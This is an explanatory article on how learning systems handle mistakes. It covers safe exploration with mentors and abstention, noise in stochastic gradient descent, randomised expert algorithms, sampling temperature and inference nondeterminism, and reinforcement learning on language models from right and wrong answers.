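Adding a third action, staying put for a reward of 0.5, would not restore the guarantee. An agent that stays forever avoids Hell, but if Heaven was available, it loses 0.5 reward per round, so its regret after a million rounds is again 500,000.

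A gambler who plays the wrong machine in the slot-machine problem loses little and learns something useful for later rounds. In Heaven or Hell, the agent learns everything from its first choice but cannot use what it learned, because that choice cannot be undone.

One response is to judge the agent by whether it does as well as possible from where it is now, rather than comparing it with an agent that made the right choice at the start. An agent in Hell passes this test, since no action there is better than any other.

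### Agents that have to try everything

This lenient standard is called asymptotic optimality. An agent satisfies the strong version if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. Cohen and colleagues proved that even this standard is dangerous to aim for. Their argument applies to any behaviour the agent could repeat, such as pressing an unmarked button.

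1. Suppose the agent presses the button a limited number of times and then stops for good.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has observed so far, but in which one more press would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. An agent that is sure to do well eventually in every possible world cannot ignore this one, so it has to press the button again. The same reasoning applies after each press, and the agent therefore presses it infinitely often.
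4. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. With unlimited presses, the chance of survival falls to zero.

The agent can escape destruction only if the opportunity disappears, for example because somebody locks the button away. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent will end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to cause its own destruction. They justify the word "incapacitated" by arguing that a real-world agent, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose much of its normal capacity before it could no longer reach any destructive state.

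The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that had found one would have no reason to keep exploring. The conclusion holds even without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers have designed so far.

One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not try, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

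Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem is fundamental and will not fade as AI improves, whereas crashes by self-driving cars might. Their conclusion is fair for agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance and still seek a guarantee in all of them. How far it applies to a system that starts with reliable knowledge about falling from heights is less clear. The theorem also gives no time scale, so destruction could be very far off. An agent can also avoid the problem by giving up the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their result.

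### Letting somebody else explore

Heaven or Hell stops being a problem if someone can tell the agent which action is safe. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, the probability that it defers falls towards zero, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

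The experiment placed Mentee on a grid of 100 squares with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while a trap gave −30 in every round from then on. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, while deferring to the mentor in only about 7% of steps.

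Mentee explores as safely as its mentor, but the agent as a whole has no safety guarantee. While trying to earn reward, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and enter a trap. The guarantee that Mentee will match the mentor does not rule this out, because the two are compared only from Mentee's current situation, even if that situation is a trap.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a stronger guarantee needs more than a mentor. To illustrate their worst case with invented figures, suppose the agent's situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 intervals. In each interval, one of two actions is perfectly safe, while the other carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Knowing which action is safe in one interval does not help the agent work out which is safe in any other.

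If the agent faces a million random situations and asks for help 1,000 times, it gets no help in at least 9,000 of the intervals. It has to guess there and will be wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess is nearly harmless, but the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have avoided one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that, in the worst case, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 for any agent that asks for help in an ever smaller share of rounds.

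### How asking for help can give a guarantee

The agent in this example fails because the mentor's behaviour has no learnable pattern. Guarantees are possible if the mentor follows a rule from a family that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes in ordinary online learning. A finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is enough if the situations the agent meets are not too concentrated in a few places.

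The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues combines this with an assumption called local generalisation, which is that an action the mentor took in one state is almost as good in a similar state. Each state of the world is a point in n-dimensional space, and reusing the action in another state loses at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two states. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably call for the same response. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only the spot's size would violate the assumption.

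The agent observes no rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers. In each round, it proceeds as follows.

1. It observes the current state, and a prediction algorithm guesses what the mentor would do.
2. Among the unfamiliar states in which it has already asked for help, it looks for the nearest one where the mentor took the action that it has just predicted.
3. If no such state lies within a set distance ε, it asks for help, copies the mentor's action and stores the example.
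4. If there is one, it takes the predicted action. In a small random share of these rounds it also asks the mentor, but uses the answer only to correct the prediction algorithm.

The prediction algorithm limits how often the agent chooses wrongly without help, and the distance test limits how much harm each wrong choice can do. If the algorithm saw every answer, the number of wrong predictions would have a fixed limit. It sees only some, so the limit is higher and grows slowly with the number of rounds. The harm from each wrong choice is at most L × ε, because the mentor took the same action in a state at most ε away.

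When the agent expects to run for longer, it uses a smaller ε, which lowers the chance that any of its mistakes ruins the run, even though it makes more of them. Suppose that the states lie on a line from 0 to 1 and that L is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an agent that runs for a million rounds makes about 32 mistakes, each with at most a 0.001 chance of ruining the run, for a total risk of about 3%. Over 100 million rounds, it makes about 100 mistakes with a risk of at most 0.0001 each, and the total risk falls to 1%.

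The last step of the proof turns this risk into regret. A single irreversible mistake can cost the agent at most the reward from all the remaining rounds, so its regret is at most about the number of rounds, T, times the total risk. Since the risk shrinks as T increases, regret grows more slowly than T. Plaut and colleagues obtain the same rate, again leaving aside constants and logarithms, for regret and for the number of requests for help:

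T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

They believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment with unlimited states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. But the rate gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

| Dimensions (n) | Growth rate | Share of rounds with a request, over a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 10% |
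|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 93% | 10²⁰² |

These figures assume all constants in the formula are 1, so they show only the pattern. The pattern arises because the agent needs many more examples in higher dimensions before most states look familiar. To have an example in every cell of width 0.1, it needs 10 examples on a line but 10 billion in ten dimensions. A description of a patient or a traffic scene could easily have hundreds of dimensions, and the agent could then ask for help in nearly every round without violating the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of examples collected beforehand could improve this considerably.

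They also acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure the similarity of states perfectly, and reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs remains an open problem. A mentor must also be available to answer. Because the agent's regret is measured against the mentor's performance, an agent that learns from a reckless driver can satisfy the theorem's guarantee and still crash.

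According to one survey of earlier work, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can eventually do as well as the best possible policy even if its mentor does not, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result requires a finite number of states, so the agent could in time ask the mentor about each one.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input and can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, which means following a policy prepared in advance. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent learns nothing by abstaining, so it must commit to find out whether committing is safe. A "knows what it knows" learner, by contrast, receives the correct label whenever it abstains.

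The agent starts out knowing that the prepared policy works well on one typical input and that the policy's reward cannot change faster than a known rate, L, as inputs become less similar to that one. The possible damage from committing is therefore limited on a nearly typical input but enormous on a very unusual one.

Liaw and Plaut show that if extremely unusual inputs are common enough that the average distance from the typical input is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once, so they would fail in this way.

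They then show that caution is sometimes not enough. Suppose the agent will run for 1,000 rounds, every input is at a distance of 1,000 from the typical one, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. A single attempt would show which, but it could lose 999, while abstaining throughout could forgo 1,000. Either way, the agent may lose about as much as it could have earned in the whole run, so it again faces a version of Heaven or Hell.

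Between these extremes, cautious trial and error works. The algorithm abstains on any input farther than ln T from the typical input, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, that distance is 13.8. It divides the remaining region into small cells and commits in each cell until the results there show that committing does harm. If the inputs come independently from one fixed source, the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

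This agent makes mistakes on purpose, but only where the possible loss has a known limit. It gives up reward on unusual inputs that would have been safe, and its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. The model also does not include true traps. Liaw and Plaut note that a long enough run would make any given loss tolerable, which is not true of a fatal crash.

### What a learner in an unknown environment has to accept

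A learner that must find out for itself which actions are good can be guaranteed to succeed in any environment only if it makes some exploratory mistakes. The Lai–Robbins bound gives the minimum number of these mistakes for slot machines. Varied circumstances can make the mistakes less deliberate but do not eliminate them. When some mistakes are irreversible, exploring is not enough, and the guarantee must rest on outside knowledge, which may come from a mentor, a safe default action, or practice in a simulator where crashes do no harm. Without such knowledge, a learner can still act sensibly on its beliefs, as a Bayes-optimal agent does, but its success is not guaranteed.

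Outside knowledge matters more here than the learner's intelligence. A more capable learner could draw better conclusions from what it already knows about similar situations, and so need less help, but in a true Heaven or Hell problem it would have no relevant knowledge to use.

Cohen and colleagues compare the situation to childhood. Parents spend years keeping a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck, and hope the child will learn to recognise dangers it must never test. Plaut and colleagues mention a related way of learning that their model leaves out. Someone who survives serious food poisoning will probably be more careful about food afterwards, and surviving bad experiences might likewise teach an agent without a mentor to avoid catastrophes.

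## What randomness adds to error and what it removes

Learners also use randomness for purposes other than exploration. Stochastic gradient descent picks its training examples at random, some prediction algorithms draw their answers at random, and chatbots usually draw each word from a probability distribution. Randomness causes one measurable part of training error, which a deterministic version would avoid. In other cases, removing the randomness leaves the mistakes in place or adds new ones.

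### The error that noisy steps leave behind

In practice, stochastic gradient descent usually computes each correction from a mini-batch, a random group of perhaps 32 to 512 training examples. The correction is right on average but slightly off each time. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work out the effect for a model with a single weight, x, and a loss of ½μx². The loss is lowest at x = 0, and μ measures how sharply it curves upward on either side. The true slope at x is μx, but the learner sees μx + ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A step of size η then changes the weight to

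(1 − ημ)x − ηξ

The first term moves the weight closer to the minimum and the second adds fresh noise, so even a weight exactly at the minimum will usually move away from it on the next step.

After many steps, the starting point no longer matters and the variance of the weight, v, settles at a constant value. The new noise is independent of the current weight, so the two variances add up:

v = (1 − ημ)²v + η²σ², and therefore v = ησ²/(μ(2 − ημ))

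The formula holds if ημ is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and ends up farther away than it began.

With μ = σ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the variance is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, so the weight is typically about 0.23 away from its best value. Halving the step size to 0.05 lowers the variance to about 0.026. The average excess loss, μv/2, is 0.026 for the larger step size and 0.013 for the smaller one. Further training at the same step size does not reduce it. With the smaller step size, covering 99% of the initial distance to the minimum takes about 90 steps on average instead of 44.

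An engineer can avoid this compromise by starting with large steps and shrinking them. Robbins and Monro, whom *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) credits with the original form of stochastic gradient descent, gave their names to the two standard conditions on the step sizes η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on:

Σηₜ = ∞ and Σηₜ² < ∞

The first condition lets the learner reach the minimum from any starting point. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on break it, and in the example above they would take the weight only halfway to the minimum on average, however long training lasted. The second condition limits the total noise, because each step adds a variance of ηₜ²σ². Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. They average out the noise, so the variance after T steps is 1/T, or 0.001 after 1,000 steps.

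The same conditions guarantee less for neural networks, whose loss surfaces are irregular. Hu and colleagues restate a standard result that the slope shrinks towards zero on average, so training approaches a level point but not necessarily the lowest one.

Averaging the weights from many steps also reduces the noise. For a quadratic loss such as ½μx², the long-run average is exactly at the minimum. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) shows that for other losses, the average generally stays slightly away from the minimum as long as the step size is constant.

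Hu and colleagues tested these remedies on an image generator with 675 million parameters. Their baseline already averaged the model's weights. Cutting the step size a hundredfold over 40,000 steps improved the images at four of the five points in training where they tried it and slightly worsened them at the fifth. Keeping the steps large but averaging over an ever longer stretch of training beat the baseline at every checkpoint they compared. The combination with the least variation in its weights did not perform best, because small steps also slow learning.

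### Whether noisy batches generalise better

All of this concerns the training loss, but a model can bring that loss almost as low as possible and still make many mistakes on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks until their loss stopped improving. One image classifier then got 99.6% of its training images right but only 49.6% of new ones. Smaller steps could hardly have helped, since it made almost no mistakes on the training images.

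To compare batch sizes, researchers trained each network once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches containing a tenth of the training data, which give much less noisy corrections. All the networks fitted their training data well with both batch sizes, but the small batches gave better results on new data in all six cases, by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points.

Keskar and colleagues attributed the gap to the shape of the loss surface. A slight change in the weights raises the loss steeply at a sharp minimum but very little at a flat one. Because the loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for training data, a solution at a sharp minimum may fit new data badly. On the paper's measure of sharpness, one network scored about 9 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training. They proposed that noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima until they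 reach one too wide for the noise to push them out.

A large batch also means fewer steps per pass through the data, so the comparison varied the number of steps as well as the noise. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argued that adjusting the training procedure, including the number of steps, could close the gap.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, went much further and removed mini-batches altogether. They trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, and computed every correction from all 50,000.

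| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and gentler step sizes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the size of each correction | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with larger steps and a penalty on steep slopes | 3,000 | 95.68% |

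The penalty applies to the slope of the loss on small, fixed groups of images. It discourages solutions that are good on average but where the losses on some groups still slope in different directions. Earlier theoretical work had found that stochastic gradient descent has a similar built-in bias.

The full-batch runs in the table still flipped and cropped the images at random. To remove this last source of chance during training, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of the dataset beforehand and kept them fixed. Full-batch training on these copies reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for stochastic gradient descent on the same copies. Only the preparation, such as the choice of initial weights, still involved chance.

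Two smaller results from the same experiments also suggest that randomness is not what makes mini-batch training accurate. When the program used the same mini-batches in the same order on every pass, accuracy was still 95.25%. Adding artificial noise to full-batch training did not make it as accurate as mini-batch training, and one kind of noise lowered accuracy to 61%.

Stochastic gradient descent is still the practical choice, because the successful full-batch runs needed ten times as many passes through the data, plus extra computation for the penalty. But on this task at least, good generalisation didn't require randomness, and randomness wasn't the source of the remaining mistakes, since a model trained without it still got nearly 5% of the held-out images wrong.

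### One pass or many

Whether noise helps depends largely on whether training repeats its data. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared repeated passes over the data with a single pass, which has been usual for large language models. With repeated data, noisier runs often produced better models. With fresh data, less noisy runs were better after any given number of steps. Increasing the batch size partway through a single-pass run made the loss drop sharply and then follow nearly the same curve as in a run that had used large batches from the start. The noise had therefore kept the loss higher without leading the model to a different kind of solution.

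Small batches can still be better for a single pass, because each step takes less computation. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, trained language models with batches as small as one sequence of text and got equal or better results for the same amount of computation. Earlier attempts were often unstable, which they attribute to a setting that controls how long past corrections influence later ones. They suggest that most language-model training stops far from any minimum, where many noisy steps that each take little computation help more than a few accurate ones. This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues, who compared runs by number of steps, not by amount of computation.

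As developers run short of new text, they may have to train on the same text repeatedly, and noise then becomes useful again. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a better batch size raised the number of useful passes over the data from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 40 to 112 for one about a tenth of that size. According to the paper, this is probably because noise from smaller batches keeps the model from overfitting the repeated text.

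Researchers still disagree about how noise has this effect. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) supports part of the original explanation. Full-batch training tends to drift towards a curvature of 2/η, the limit of stability in the one-weight example. The paper derives why mini-batch noise keeps the curvature below that limit, with smaller batches giving flatter solutions. But flatness may not explain the effect. In *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Lan and Schäfer (2025) constructed cases in which stochastic gradient descent avoided a misleading solution even though that solution had the wider and deeper valley. They argue that the algorithm favours solutions that would change little with a different sample of training data.

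In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) acknowledge that the evidence linking flatness to generalisation is mixed. One difficulty is that rescaling a network's weights can change its measured sharpness without changing its outputs. They also find that for Adam, the method used to train most language models, changing the batch size can reverse a given setting's effect on sharpness.

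The benefit also varies by task. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports on adapting an image model to new categories from a few examples. On satellite images, accuracy was 77.4% with batches of a quarter of the data and 69.0% with full batches, but on photographs of pets the smaller batches did not improve accuracy. Artificial noise made almost no difference. However, it was much weaker than the noise from mini-batches, so the comparison cannot show whether the amount of noise or its pattern matters.

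### Randomness against an opponent

In online prediction, randomness can prevent mistakes that no deterministic method can avoid. The mistake bounds described earlier limit how often an opponent can fool a deterministic learner, but only if one of the candidate rules is exactly right. If none is, the learner can keep making mistakes forever.

*Lecture Notes: Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) proves this with two "experts", meaning any sources of predictions. In an email example, one expert labels every message spam and the other labels every message good. The learner sees both predictions and makes its own, and the opponent then declares the opposite label correct. After 10,000 emails, the learner has made 10,000 mistakes. Exactly one expert was wrong each time, so the better of the two made at most 5,000. Therefore, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than twice as many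 mistakes as the best expert.

With more than two options, a fixed method can do even worse compared with the best single option. Suppose a driver chooses among ten routes by a fixed method, and an opponent blocks the chosen route every day. The driver is always stuck, although at least one route is blocked on no more than a tenth of the days. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves the general version of this result.

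A learner that tossed a fair coin would make only 5,000 mistakes on average on the 10,000 emails, if the opponent had to fix each label before the toss. But it would also average 5,000 mistakes if every email were spam, when following the first expert would produce none. Randomised weighted majority, which *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) attributes to Littlestone and Warmuth, does well in both cases.

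1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each email, the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and repeats that expert's prediction.
3. Once the label is known, the learner multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by 1 − ε, where ε is a small number.

The proof, as Hazan gives it, follows the total weight of the n experts. If the experts that are wrong about an email hold 30% of the weight, the learner has a 30% chance of a mistake and the total weight falls by 0.3 × ε of its value. The total therefore shrinks whenever the learner is likely to be wrong. But it can never be lower than the weight of the best expert, which is (1 − ε)ᴸ after that expert has made L mistakes. Comparing the two gives

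expected mistakes ≤ (1 + ε)L + (ln n)/ε

For a run of T emails, setting ε to √(ln n / T) keeps the expected regret to at most 2√(T ln n). With two experts and 10,000 emails, the learner is expected to make at most about 167 more mistakes than the better expert, whereas the deterministic learner made at least 5,000 more. Over a million emails, the limit is about 1,665, or fewer than two extra mistakes per 1,000 emails. *Streaming Algorithms for Learning with Experts* (2023) notes that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

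The guarantee fails if the opponent sees the random draw before choosing the label. Randomising removes only the mistakes that come from being predictable. If fair coin tosses determined the labels, every method would get half of them wrong on average.

Without an opponent, randomising can increase error. Suppose 70% of emails of a certain kind are spam and nothing distinguishes them from the other 30%. A filter that always predicts spam is wrong 30% of the time. One that randomly predicts spam 70% of the time is wrong 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time.

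### Temperature and answers that vary

A language model's random choice of words raises the same issue. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling program draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At 0, the program always picks the most likely token.

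A model might assign probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three one-word answers to a question. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. If the first answer is correct, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cuts the error rate from 40% to zero. If the second is correct, the same change raises the error rate from 70% to 100%. A deterministic model repeats its mistakes, so a user can't detect them by asking the same question again. Methods that take a vote among several sampled answers depend on the variation that a temperature of 0 is supposed to remove.

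In practice, a temperature of 0 does not always make the answers identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the same prompt and at this setting. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Starting with 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, even on a graphics processor. This counts against a common explanation for the varying answers, which is that the processor does many calculations in parallel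 and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

The main cause is that a server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the program adds numbers. The same question sent at a busier moment may therefore produce slightly different probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first, and all the text after that point may then differ.

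Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally takes 26. Exact repeatability can also help training. In one reinforcement learning experiment, small numerical differences between the program that generated answers and the one that learned from them made the reward collapse partway through. Training went smoothly once the two programs matched exactly, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

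Neither the variation nor its removal had much effect on accuracy. The original 1,000 answers were identical for their first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, so an error in the date would have appeared in all of them. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city.

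## Whether error is what drives learning

Whether machines learn from their mistakes depends on what "mistake" means. Most training methods need a gap between the learner's output and the desired one, which can exist even when the output is correct. Fewer methods need the learner to get something wrong, and engineers using those methods can often make the wrong answers harmless or have someone else supply the missing knowledge.

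### Learning from a right answer

Gradient descent keeps adjusting the spam filter even after it sorts every training email correctly, and other models learn from right answers too. Suppose one has to choose among three answers. It computes a score for each, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: 70% for the correct answer and 20% and 10% for the other two. The target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. With the same loss as the spam filter's, the slope with respect to each score is

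predicted probability − target

The three slopes are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the correct answer's score goes up and the other two go down. If the training program could change the scores directly instead of only through the weights, a step size of 1 would raise the correct answer's probability from 70% to 79%.

If the model had given the correct answer a probability of only 20%, the slope for that answer would have been −0.8. Wrong answers therefore tend to bring larger corrections, but the size of the correction doesn't jump when a wrong answer becomes a right one.

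Only some learners need a mistake in order to change. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) trained a perceptron, which changes its weights only when it is wrong, and a small neural network, which also learns from right answers. The network's output can be anything between 0 and 1, so it almost always differs from the target, and the network learns from that difference even when its answer is right.

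A gap between prediction and outcome does not guarantee that anything is learned. Suppose 70% of emails of a certain kind are spam, and a filter gives each of them a 0.7 probability of being spam. Each spam email pushes the filter's score up by 0.3 times the step size, and each good one pushes it down by 0.7 times the step size. Over 100 such emails, the 70 spam emails push the score up by a total of 70 × 0.3 = 21 times the step size, and the 30 good ones push it down by 30 × 0.7 = 21 times the step size. Every email leaves a gap, but on average the filter does not change, because it already gives the best probability that its inputs allow.

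### When a group of answers has to disagree

Wrong answers matter more when nobody gives the model a correct answer to copy. In one common way of training language models on mathematics, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program checks only whether each final answer is right. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then scores each solution against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

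Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and six of eight solutions are right. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero.

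If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is highest when the model succeeds half the time.

| Chance of solving the problem | Reward variance | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
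| 99% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.8% |

A model that solves a problem 99% of the time therefore learns nothing from 92% of its groups. Larger groups would contain a wrong answer more often, but the model would still write an average of 100 solutions for each wrong one.

A model can also learn nothing from constant failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task so hard that every attempt failed. Because all the attempts in each group got the same result, the correction was zero from the first step, and the reward stayed flat for 156 steps. The paper recommends starting with problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others, and stopping early if the first steps produce no groups with mixed results. It also argues that reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already does sometimes.

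The signal depends on differences in reward, which can exist even when no answer is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) deals with instructions with no single correct response, where the reward is a graded score based on a list of criteria. If two acceptable essays scored 7 and 9, that difference would be enough to train the model to favour the second.

### Training on wrong answers alone

An all-wrong group produces no signal because GRPO subtracts the average, but researchers can leave that step out. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* to separate the effects of right and wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts at each. Right answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. One version learned only from its right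 answers and another only from its wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained versions on both kinds of answer with GRPO and with PPO, another standard method.

The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems that each version solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Version | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
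| Before this training | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

A model that learned only from wrong answers did almost as well on its first attempt at a problem as one trained with the best method. Learning only from right answers also improved first attempts, but the model then solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than it had before training.

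Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by calculating how a single word choice changes the model's scores. Suppose the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and picks the first. If the resulting answer is wrong, the first word's score falls by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 times the step size. The others rise by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 times the step size, so most of the increase goes to the alternative that was already more likely. If the answer is right, all three changes have the opposite sign. The 30% word's score then falls the most, even if that word would also have led to a correct solution. Repeatedly rewarding the same few solutions therefore makes the others rare.

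The same formula makes confident mistakes slow to correct. When a word with a probability of 99% appears in a wrong answer, it falls by 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01, about 1/24 as much as the 60% word. Zhu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it protects ordinary grammar from corrections meant for bad arithmetic, but it also protects confident errors in the arithmetic itself. In the supervised case described above, a confident wrong answer would receive a correction close to the maximum.

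Wrong answers helped in this experiment, but training on right answers alone produced 10.9 of the 13.4 percentage points that the best method added to first-attempt accuracy. The gains from wrong answers depended on what the model already knew. A second model, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.5% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt in its "thinking" mode, which lets it reason at length. With that mode off, training on wrong answers alone raised its score to 94.0%, while training on right answers alone did not improve it.

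The experiments covered only models from the Qwen family. Training on wrong answers alone noticeably reduced performance when it continued for hundreds of steps. Including right answers at a tenth of their normal weight avoided the decline. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long training may need some reinforcement of right answers to stay stable.

### Choosing problems that the model sometimes fails

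Groups without disagreement waste computation, so developers now select problems by how often the model solves them. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes adjusting every training environment at the start so that the model succeeds half the time. The developers find that difficulty with Thompson sampling, the method described earlier for choosing between slot machines.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026) uses a simpler test. The model attempts each question four times, and the developers label it trivial if all four answers are right, learnable if one to three are, and challenging if none are. They leave trivial questions out of the main phases of training and save the challenging ones for a later phase. With only four attempts, chance plays a large part in the sorting. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time has a 66% chance of counting as trivial.

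The right selection of problems changes as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) repeats the measurement before each of three rounds and moves to harder problems once the model has largely mastered the easier ones. *Learning from Failures* (2026) similarly gives priority to problems with a moderate success rate when it reuses old ones.

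When a training programme makes its exercises harder as the model improves, the error rate during training depends largely on the difficulty its designers choose. A model could fail half its exercises in both the first week and the last, although by the last week it would solve nearly all the problems from the first. A high error rate during training is therefore a poor guide to how often the finished model will be wrong in use.

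### The 85% rule

Wilson and colleagues asked which error rate makes a learner improve fastest. They considered tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Let Δ be the strength of the evidence for the correct answer. The learner perceives Δ plus random noise, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and it answers wrongly if the noise outweighs the evidence. For noise with a normal distribution, the error rate is

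F(−Δ/σ)

where F(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Learning reduces the noise, so a natural measure of skill is β = 1/σ, and the error rate becomes F(−βΔ).

The derivation then takes three steps.

1. A small increase in skill lowers the error rate by an amount proportional to Δ × p(βΔ), where p is the bell-shaped normal density. A learner that follows the slope of its error rate therefore improves fastest when this product is largest.
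2. The product is proportional to Δ × exp(−β²Δ²/2). Its derivative with respect to Δ is proportional to (1 − β²Δ²) × exp(−β²Δ²/2), which is zero when βΔ = 1.
3. The best exercise is therefore one in which the evidence is exactly one standard deviation of the noise. The error rate is then F(−1), or 15.87%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 85%.

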